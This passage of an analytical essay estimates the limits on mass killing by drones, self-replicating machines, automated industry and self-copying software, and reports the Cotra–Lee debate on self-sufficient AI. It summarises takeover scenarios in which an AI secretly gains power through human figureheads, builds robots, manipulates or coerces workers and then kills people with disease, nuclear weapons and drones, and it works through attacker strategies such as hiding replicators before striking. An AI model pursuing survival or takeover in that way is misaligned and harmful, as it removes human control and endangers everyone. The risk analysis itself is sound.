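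Manufacturing matters again for ten million deaths, but less than it appears from the table, because output is growing quickly. Russia can now make as many drones in a day as it made in a month three years ago. Ukraine's defense ministry received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). If the two countries' combined annual output started at 14 million and doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 240 million early in the fifth year, rather than in the eighteenth at constant output.

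Four or five years would also give people time to adapt. Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens but now often have only a few men, Firsov told UA.News, and tanks are now rare at the front. But adaptation doesn't always protect the people being targeted. Between September and November, the Unmanned Systems Forces' monthly count of casualties inflicted rose by almost half, while their reported cost per casualty fell.

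At ten million deaths, the tightest limit is probably whether suppliers are willing to continue, because the attacker would need them for years. Ukraine's plan to reach 20 million drones a year depends on money from its allies, who are paying to stop an invasion. They would be unlikely to keep paying for the slaughter of civilians around the world, and China could stop selling motors and batteries. A country that made all its own parts would be less vulnerable to foreign suppliers, but it would still need its own workers, taxpayers and soldiers to continue. Governments have kept people at such work before, so this limit might not stop an attacker.

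An attempt to kill everyone would face all of these limits. At 24 drones per death, killing 8.3 billion people would take about 200 billion drones. Making that many would take 14,000 years at the 2026 production rate, or about 14 years if output doubled every year. The factory workers would have to keep making drones until almost everyone else was dead, even though they would be targets too.

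## Machines that build copies of themselves

Machines that built their own successors would remove the need for factory workers willing to keep making drones. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the 1940s and have found nothing in logic or physics that rules them out. The hard part is supplying them with materials and components.

### Von Neumann's constructor

An old objection to self-copying machines is that they lead to an infinite regress. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

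The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, found a way around this in the late 1940s. His machine has four components:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a given set of parts if it has a description to follow
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a stored description of the constructor, the copier and the controller

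The controller first has the constructor follow the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller. Then it has the copier duplicate the description. Finally, it puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches the machine on. This avoids the regress because the description does not need to describe itself; the machine uses it once as instructions and once as something to copy. Living cells do much the same with DNA, although von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew DNA's structure.

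Von Neumann also pointed out that the description can include an extra device that plays no part in copying. The machine then builds that device, which could be a solar panel or a gun, along with each copy and passes on the plans for it.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, Freitas and Gilbreath's (1982) edited record of a 1980 NASA study, describes von Neumann's physical picture of a machine that copies itself. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, throws back those it doesn't need, and joins the right ones together. Von Neumann described this version only informally. He used an imaginary checkerboard, on which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its four neighbors, to prove rigorously that a pattern on such a board can build a copy of itself.

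The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but not that it is easy, because the sea supplies finished parts. Von Neumann knew that the problem becomes trivial if the supplied parts are already close to a complete machine. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. An assessment of any self-copying robot should therefore consider how much of the copy people had already made.

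### Closure and the lunar factory

The NASA team tried to design a machine that could copy itself from raw soil. They proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon that would unfold into a solar-powered factory 120 meters across. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical section would extract the useful elements, and other sections would make parts and assemble them. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy. If every factory copied itself once a year, there would be 512 factories in the tenth working year and 524,288 in the twentieth. The team called its figures crude, and its estimates of the seed's mass ranged from 63 to 146 tons.

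A self-replicating factory needs closure in matter, energy and information. It has to make every kind of part it contains, in large enough numbers and fast enough. If it can't make a part, its designers have to add a machine that can, and the factory must then make that machine's parts too.

Suppose that a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and that making each kind requires, on average, q further kinds. The full list is then

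1,000 × (1 + q + q² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − q)

as long as q is below 1. If q is 0.5, the factory needs 2,000 kinds of part, and if q is 0.9, it needs 10,000. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. The world economy makes all its own machines, so the list does end somewhere, but Freitas and Gilbreath say that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

A factory with the right machines may still lack the elements it needs. The team calculated that 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil would supply more than 90 percent of the elements, by mass, in each kilogram of product. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms of soil for the team's own design, which used only 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 kilograms for the 84 elements that American industry used. Because the last few percent require so much soil, the team suggested that the factory meet 90 to 95 percent of its own needs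 and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamins." They tend to be light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A single vitamin, a part that the machines cannot make themselves, can limit how large their population grows. Suppose that a robot and all its descendants copy themselves once a month, that each copy needs one imported control board, and that 10,000 boards are in store. After 13 months there are 8,192 robots and 1,809 boards left. The boards run out during the next month, and growth stops at 10,000 copies. Twice as many boards would allow only one more month of growth.

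Regular deliveries of boards would not bring back exponential growth, because 1,000 new boards a month would let the population grow by at most 1,000 robots a month. If each robot lasted ten years and its board wore out with it, the population would level off at 120,000. Robots that salvaged boards from broken robots could keep their numbers steady but not increase them. Robots that could use the chips in abandoned phones and cars would have a far larger supply, but it would still run out.

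A manufacturer could leave out a vital part on purpose. The NASA study discusses selling "mule" factories, which can make goods but lack some process or software they need to reproduce. It also predicts a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let them reproduce. Missing software would be easy to smuggle in, but a chip factory would be much harder.

### What researchers have built

No one has built anything like the lunar factory. Researchers have called some machines self-replicating, but these copy much less of themselves than the lunar factory would, and people supply the rest.

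Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in the mid-2000s to develop a 3D printer that could print many of its own parts. In 2008, a RepRap printed a set of plastic parts for a second one. These were roughly half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and put everything together. Bowyer's group estimated that about 4,500 of the printers were built in two and a half years. This growth depended on thousands of hobbyists doing the assembly.

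Hod Lipson, Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University automated the assembly instead. They described their robot in Nature in 2005. It was a stack of four 10-centimeter cubes that could swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. It bent over, picked up more cubes from fixed feeding points, and built a copy in about two and a half minutes. The copy could then help to build another. But each cube came with its own motor, computer and program, and the researchers kept the feeding points stocked. The robot only joined ready-made parts, which is fairly close to completing a copy by inserting a fuse.

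Xenobots are clusters of living frog cells that swim in a dish. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and colleagues reported that xenobots could push loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimming clusters within days. Xenobots with their natural round shape died out after a generation or two. A computer search found a shape like Pac-Man that lasted up to four generations. The researchers had to supply fresh frog cells for each generation, and those cells already contained molecular machinery and stored food.

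Lipson's later group at Columbia University reported in 2025 on robots made of magnetic bars that can lengthen and shorten. The robots picked up more bars and built them into their bodies. One used an added bar like a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. In a paper on the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish replication from repair and from growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass. The Columbia robots mostly grew. Self-repair of this kind could matter for persistence, but every bar the robots absorbed was a finished machine with a motor and a battery.

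Robots have also helped to make robots in factories for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open such a plant in 1980, with 100 supervisory staff and about $70 million of output in its first year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a scheme in which one microscopic robot arm builds a second, the two build two more, and so on. The arms would multiply exponentially, but their parts, power and instructions would all come from outside. Freitas and Merkle call the scheme inherently safe because anyone could stop it by cutting off the supply.

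In March 2011, according to Fabbaloo's *Wanted* (2011), the US Navy asked small businesses for a swarm of micro-robots that could manufacture new materials and components. Ackerman, in *No, the Navy Is Not Trying to Start the Robot Apocalypse*, wrote that the products could include other robots. But in the passages Ackerman quotes, the Navy asks for robots that pick up and place objects, print inks and join components, not for the self-reproducing drones that Smithsonian magazine mentioned.

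The likely motive was supply, since Popular Science's *The Navy Wants a Swarm of Semi-Autonomous Breeding Robots* suggested that a damaged ship could make its own spare parts at sea rather than wait for a delivery. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, later funded a similar project at the research institute SRI. Hackaday's *Micro Robots Are Scary Awesome* (2014) describes SRI's ant-sized robots, which can use tools. They need an outside magnetic field to move, so they could not spread out of control.

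These projects automated assembly or the printing of simple parts. None made a motor, a battery or a chip from raw materials, which is most of the difficulty.

### Runaway replicators

The physicist Freeman Dyson predicted in a 1972 lecture that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines within the next century. Freitas and Merkle count him among the first scientists to express concern about machines that could replicate without limit in the natural environment.

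Drexler made the worry famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler's machines would be the size of bacteria and would build things by placing molecules one at a time. The closure problem changes at that scale because a machine that assembles molecules needs no separate chip factory or steelworks. If it is made mostly of carbon, it can get its materials and energy from living things. Drexler warned that such replicators could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." This became known as the gray goo problem.

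The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who had edited the NASA study, calculated how fast this could happen. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he assumed that the simplest such machine would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. Its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours if nothing slowed them down, and he went on to examine what would.

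Self-copying machines that drifted on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the globe, although an attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 sites. The machines could also run short of materials. Existing designs called for 19 to 41 times as much sulfur, by share of weight, as living things contain, so the machines might spend most of their time waiting for sulfur. Freitas thought better designs could ease some shortages.

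The most important limit is heat. Freitas estimated that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so the total is

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ joules

If the machines released this energy over about 20 months, the average power would be around 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 500 times what humanity uses. That would warm the planet by about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the level that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect. If the final doubling took only 12 days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water.

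Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about Freitas's paper but welcomed its hard numbers in a debate that had too often dealt in generalities. The numbers make Drexler's "matter of days" look unlikely, but they depend heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas also considered a far more efficient chemistry that would release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. With that chemistry, the machines could finish in about 14 hours for the same warming, although nobody knew how to build them.

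The heat limit is also much less useful against a weapon. All living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a ten-thousandth of the mass of all living matter. Building that mass of machines over a month would take less power than humanity already uses, so satellites monitoring the planet for extra heat would detect nothing unusual. Freitas suggested that a deliberate attacker would have its machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start destroying. He proposed looking for such machines by sampling air, soil and even living cells, which would take vast numbers of tiny monitoring machines.

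Some of the warning times are also short. In one of Freitas's scenarios, solar-powered machines multiplying in the air block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it 3.5 hours later. Freitas's defense is a fleet of tiny machines with nets that would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours, but the fleet would have to be built beforehand. The solar-powered machines would multiply more slowly once the sky was dark, so the defenders could catch up, and very sensitive dust monitors might give more warning.

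A finite stock of defenders can in principle hold a growing population in check. In Freitas's model, the mass of defenders needed is

(time to find and destroy one replicator ÷ time for a replicator to copy itself) × mass of replicators

If a defender takes one hour to find and destroy a replicator, and a replicator takes 100 hours to copy itself, one defender is enough for every hundred replicators of the same size. If copying takes only 100 seconds, each replicator requires 36 defenders.

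Freitas and Merkle concluded that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort. They opposed giving up the research because they thought a ban would fail and mainly hold back the people working on defenses. Joy had objected in his essay that such a defensive shield might attack the biosphere itself, much as an immune system can attack its own body.

### Factories without free-living replicators

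Drexler later tried to calm the fear. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can survive and copy themselves in the wild. Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that non-replicating systems would be simpler and more efficient.

A free-living replicator has to find food, break it down, produce energy, navigate, protect itself and carry a complete description of itself, all inside one tiny body. A tool fixed in place in a factory needs none of this, because pipes and wires bring it purified chemicals, power and instructions. The factory can still make the parts for another factory, so production can grow exponentially. But the tools inside it would not work outside the factory without those supplies.

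Gray goo probably wouldn't happen as an industrial accident, because a company would have to spend a lot of money to add abilities that made its product worse. Freitas likewise thought machines able to eat the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. The commercial argument does little to rule out a deliberate attempt. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that somebody could build a dangerous replicator, though with great difficulty and little incentive, and wanted a ban on building one. They were more worried about non-replicating weapons made with the same technology, since those would be easier to build and more attractive to armies.

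### Bacteria and mirror bacteria

Bacteria show that free-living replicators are possible. The fastest double their numbers in 15 to 20 minutes. Cyanobacteria live on sunlight, air, water and a few minerals, so their closure is essentially complete, and they have persisted for more than two billion years.

Bacteria have not consumed the biosphere, partly because other organisms eat and infect them and partly because they can't digest everything. A new kind of replicator might not face the same limits, and the most worrying current example comes from biology.

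Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such a bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems, viruses and many antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might fail against mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants, with few natural enemies.

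A mirror bacterium might struggle to find food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and the scientists thought these could be enough for it to grow. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so it is uncertain how well one would compete outside a laboratory. In 2024 the scientists thought making one was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. Several of them had wanted to create mirror life, but the group recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

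The case of mirror bacteria supports the view that replication creates a different kind of threat, because a single release might be enough and the harm would continue after everyone responsible had stopped. It offers much less support for worrying about armed robots, because bacteria evolved a solution to the closure problem over billions of years, while a robot maker has to start with mines and chip factories. Mirror bacteria also aren't autonomous weapons in the usual sense, since they infect whatever they can rather than selecting targets. Someone who wanted a weapon that multiplied would probably get one sooner through biology than through robotics.

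### Would an army want a weapon that multiplies?

The NASA study lists military robots among the possible uses of self-replicating machines on Earth. It also gives four conditions under which replication is worthwhile: the user needs many similar products, other ways of making them would take too long, raw materials are available on site, and there is enough room.

Armies need large numbers of drones, but an army that needed them within months would choose ordinary factories over self-replicating machines. If it started with 100 machines that doubled in number every month, with no losses and unlimited materials, it would take over 13 months to reach a million. Ukrainian and Russian factories make a million drones in 26 days at their 2026 rate of about 14 million a year. The replicating machines would overtake the factories' total output in the 18th month, or in the 22nd year if they doubled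 only once a year, like the lunar factory.

A small drone also can't carry the mine, furnace and chip factory it would need to copy itself. More likely, a larger machine would build the weapon alongside copies of itself, as the extra device in von Neumann's scheme, and an enemy could bomb that larger machine like any other factory.

A military might want self-replicating machines where supply is the main problem. Machines that replaced their own losses could hold a remote island or a stretch of seabed for years without supply convoys. A country that expected bombing to destroy its factories might want many small factories that could rebuild each other. A government might also want replicating weapons as a deterrent that no first strike could eliminate, or because it believed a rival was developing them.

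The strongest military reason against self-replicating weapons is loss of control. Armies want to be able to stop an attack, spare their own troops and occupy the territory they win. By one account, more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died in China in 1942 after entering an area their own side had contaminated with cholera and other diseases. Unlike a disease, a self-replicating robot could recognize friendly forces, but an enemy who captured a working one would gain the means to make more.

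The NASA study suggests safeguards such as a counter that stops copying after a set number of generations, a radio signal that cuts the power, and predator machines that take the others apart. It predicts that a remote cutoff would be fairly easy for large factories, which have a central power supply. Machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons would be harder to control once there were many of them. The study also warns that a machine intelligent enough to repair and rewire itself might be able to remove its own restrictions.

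A more dependable safeguard would be for the army itself to supply one essential part, such as the control board. The supply of that part would then limit the number of weapons again. An army that wanted to keep control would therefore have good reason to give up unlimited replication, the property that makes replicating weapons a different kind of threat.

Not every government would be careful about weapons that copy themselves. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program, it kept tons of smallpox virus ready for use. Soviet planners wanted smallpox partly because it spreads from person to person.

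## Whether factories, robots and AI could sustain themselves without people

People still do much of the work in the industries that make and replace the world's machines. If robots and AI did all of it, the industrial system could persist and replicate itself, even if the weapons it made could do neither.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts that individual robots will remain unable to copy themselves. Machines in many factories would more plausibly make parts for one another, and only the whole set of machines could reproduce itself.

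### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed a test for self-sufficiency in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population, as Cotra defines it, includes the chips the programs run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that operate that industry.

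Just to keep running, the AI would have to use robots to repair power stations, power lines and data centers. To multiply, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power stations. To keep growing, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with hazards such as geomagnetic storms and its own pollution. These requirements amount to full closure, because no people would be left to supply a missing part.

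Besides knowing how to do all this, the AI would need enough robots in place to do it. If people were still building and repairing the power stations when they died out, the grid might fail before the AI could deploy enough robots. Cotra expects companies to deploy them quickly, because automating their own production would make it faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

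A self-sufficient system could still be slow and wasteful. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people stopped farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors do not plow on their own. She defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines alone could produce something, however little. "Parity" comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase it. Self-sufficiency requires a little more than adequacy in making AI, since a system that built ten chips a year while a thousand failed would eventually run out of them.

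Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The ten-year forecast means that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably survive and grow for centuries. Her forecast is a judgment rather than a calculation, based on her expectation that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time and that AI will become much more intelligent.

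### Why AI would need robots before it could outlast people

Cotra chose this milestone because it is connected to human extinction. AI programs need electricity and working chips, which people now provide. An AI that killed everyone before it could supply these itself would soon shut down, so it could outlast people only if it became self-sufficient first. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running.

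The LessWrong forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* turns this argument into a three-step scenario. First, an AI secretly gains power in one country through human figureheads. It then has robots build more robots, including humanoid ones that can operate machinery designed for people. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and uses drone swarms against the survivors.

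The second step is the hardest to believe. The essay suggests that it might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. It also says the robot industry would probably have to grow to about the size of the world economy. That growth would be very hard to hide, and other countries could attack before it was finished. Microscopic self-copying machines, if anyone could make them, would avoid this problem because they could multiply unseen.

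### Lee's case for a much later date

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated her forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never arrives.

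Lee's doubts come partly from watching simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was delivering lunches with wheeled robots that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 percent of cases ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

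He objects that the hands of today's humanoid robots lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands, so they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. He also objects that the robots wear out too quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

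Even good robots might not know enough to run the factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

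His last objection is that the remaining human jobs are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and deal with problems at a particular mine in Chile. Robots might do 99 percent of the work at each place, but a person would still have to be there for the other 1 percent.

This may be the most serious obstacle to self-sufficiency, because companies have little reason to remove it. If a fixed robot can do most of a job cheaply, a company is better off paying a person to bring it boxes of parts than buying a robot that can walk. Lee therefore expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time, which would be good for business but would leave thousands of supply chains dependent on people.

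### Cotra's replies

Cotra thinks software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful today. Companies already make these robots by the thousands, so many usable ones might already exist when better AI is developed.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) offers evidence for this view. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used similar machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. So a clumsy hand can do a lot under skilled control. But technicians maintained all those machines, so this evidence doesn't address Lee's point about durability.

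Cotra suggests two ways AI could acquire the unwritten knowledge involved in making chips. Companies could train AI on the work of experienced chip workers, because automating that work would be profitable. Or AI could become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Lee questions how much a chip manufacturer would gain from replacing its workers. Cotra replies that AI companies are already straining the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. She argues that automation would therefore be profitable if it helped increase chip production.

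The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked who would bother to automate the many obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do it, much as a single kind of AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. She also thinks an advanced AI might skip this stage by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

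Cotra and Lee disagree less about a weaker milestone, in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

### What would change their forecasts

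Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies make. If robots made no progress in handling unfamiliar situations over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She also wants someone to map every step of AI production, from mines to power stations, and track how many people it still needs.

Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones that were not very good, would suggest to him that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role.

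Robot numbers alone increasingly support Cotra's view. The research firm Counterpoint counted 16,000 humanoid robots installed in 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), which would be about three times the number installed in 2025.

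Few of these robots do industrial work, however. In the first half of 2026, about a third went to entertainment, 27 percent to research and data collection, and 12.8 percent to manufacturing, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The count also includes robots on wheels, which the manufacturer Unitree does not consider humanoid. IT之家 reports that factories and warehouses are still testing whether using the robots is feasible. Shipment figures also leave out how often the robots break down, which Lee considers as important as their number.

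### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought gives three doubling times for robots, each for a different kind of economy: six years, about one year, and days or weeks.

The most recent doubling in the number of industrial robots took six years, in an economy where people build and buy the robots. Growth has since been a little slower. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. At that rate, the number would double every eight years.

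The estimate of about one year assumes that AI is cheap, plentiful and able to control robots as well as people control their own bodies, but that the machines themselves are no better than today's. Forethought reaches it in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the worth of its buildings and equipment, so it could in theory double them in two years. Running factories around the clock under better management might cut this to a year or less.

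The second calculation asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers might do six times as much:

$100,000 per robot ÷ $240,000 of work per year ≈ 5 months

But the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price. It presents this as a rough note, and at one point gives a looser estimate of a few years.

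Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from much more detailed data. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminum. With figures for each industry's equipment and how quickly it wears out, they show how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output into expansion. The method comes from von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine. If the growth rate is g, the doubling time is

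ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* applies this to 398 American industries and finds a g of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. The calculation assumes that factories run at the level expected in a national emergency, a robot body costs $30,000, mining takes twice as much equipment as today, and new buildings take six months to become useful. If every factory ran nonstop, the doubling time would be nine months. If people consumed part of the output, it might be 1.2 to 2.2 years.

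Today's economy could not start growing this fast, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years to double again. By comparison, the LessWrong essay's estimate of one year for a secret robot economy looks very optimistic.

In a discussion under the first part, a commenter argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, because the industry is complex and takes years to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment needed and that a larger chip industry could make up for the delays, but said he had not studied the question in detail. Another commenter asked who would buy so many goods, and one answer was that governments in an arms race can always use more.

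The estimates of about a year assume that robots can do all the work, which Lee doubts. They are a good reason to think that an automated economy would grow quickly, but they are not evidence that one is coming soon.

An industrial explosion could also be well under way while AI still depended completely on people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But if everyone died, that task would go undone and the economy could grind to a halt.

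Forethought's estimate of days or weeks is a guess at the shortest possible doubling time after many improvements in technology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines with simple brains might do the same. Forethought supports this by extending the trend in which goods become cheaper as people make more of them. The most aggressive version of this calculation gives robots a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that nobody should extend the trend that far.

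### Do the robots have to last?

Lee's worry about durability can be put in terms of R, the replication number. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot takes six weeks to do enough work to pay for its own replacement. If each robot's elbow motor fails after one week and nobody can fix it, each robot earns only a sixth of the cost of a replacement, so R is about 0.17 and the population dies out. If each robot lasts a year, it earns enough for more than eight replacements.

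Robots would not need to last as long as people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds that a fast-growing economy would do better with cheap machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine would soon be a negligible part of it. Binder estimates that with changes like this, and no new technology beyond automation, the economy's doubling time could fall to between four and eight months.

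### From 10,000 robots to a billion

In their debate, Cotra mentions production of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Lee thinks that replacing human labor might take 100 million or a billion. Growing from 10,000 to a billion means multiplying by 100,000, and

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

so it takes about 17 doublings. The table also starts from 54,000, the number shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, and uses smaller targets.

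| Doubling time | 10,000 to 1 billion | 54,000 to 100 million | 54,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 8 months | 5 months | 3 to 4 months |
| One year | 17 years | 11 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Six years | 100 years | 65 years | 45 years |

If the number of robots doubled every year for Cotra's ten years, 54,000 robots would become about 55 million. That is far short of a billion, but Cotra speaks of "millions of bodies" for an AI civilization of reasonable size. Her forecast is possible with annual doubling if tens of millions of robots are enough and today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

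Lee's view of the growth is similar. He expects going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years, about as fast as doubling 10,000 robots every year. Since his median for self-sufficiency is 50 years, he must expect most of the delay to come before the prototype, while engineers are still trying to build a robot as capable and durable as a person. Forecasting from today's shipments without checking what the robots can do would miss most of the disagreement.

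### What self-sufficiency means for weapons

An automated economy could make weapons long before it could survive without people. Binder expects it to outproduce any rival in everything from artillery shells to drones, without workers in its arms factories. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. It could also keep making drones even when human workers would have refused. People would still own the factories and could stop production as long as the machines obeyed them.

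Machines might be able to kill everyone before they are self-sufficient. Cotra's argument applies only to an AI that wants to survive, understands that it needs people, and can act on a plan. A Harpy drone destroys itself when it hits a radar, and a misdirected force of such weapons could attack before robots were able to run the power stations. An AI whose goal did not require it to survive would have no reason to wait for those robots. An AI that did want to survive could misjudge how much it still needed people. The LessWrong essay accepts that, even without robots, AI could kill everybody and itself.

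Indifference to survival does not make a weapon more powerful, though. Without resupply, the number of drones would still be limited. They could kill a very large number of people, but extinction would probably also require something else, such as a contagious disease. Coefficient Giving suggests that a group of robots much smaller than an army could be catastrophic if they could run biological laboratories by themselves or assassinate world leaders.

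An AI could also take control of the world while it still relied on people. Cotra thinks it might manipulate or force them to do the physical work, perhaps in secret, and then use them to become self-sufficient, so she wants to know how many people AI needs. Controlling tens of millions of workers would be very difficult, but a few thousand might be manageable, especially if some of them were willing.

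The milestone therefore sets an earliest date only for an AI deliberately killing everyone and continuing to operate without them. A war that kills millions, an AI takeover, or an extinction that also destroys the machines could happen sooner. It may also be hard to tell when AI has reached the milestone. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work, a few people still help here and there, and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

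## AI software that copies itself and what it could do with weapons

A computer program can copy itself long before any industry can run without people, because copying a file takes almost no resources and the computers it needs already exist. Von Neumann knew that self-copying is trivial for a robot surrounded by nearly finished robots. Software on the internet is close to that position, since every computer there is complete except for the program.

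The copies need computers to run on, so the replication number, R, can be far above 1 while spare machines are available and fall to zero when none are left.

### Slammer and NotPetya

The worm known as Slammer began spreading on January 25, 2003. It was only 376 bytes long, and at first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds. It infected about 75,000 computers, which takes roughly 16.2 doublings. At the initial rate, that would be

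16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 2 minutes 18 seconds

The Slammer worm took about ten minutes to reach most of the vulnerable computers. Its spread slowed as its copies clogged the network and increasingly reached machines that were already infected. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic put thousands of cash machines out of service and delayed flights.

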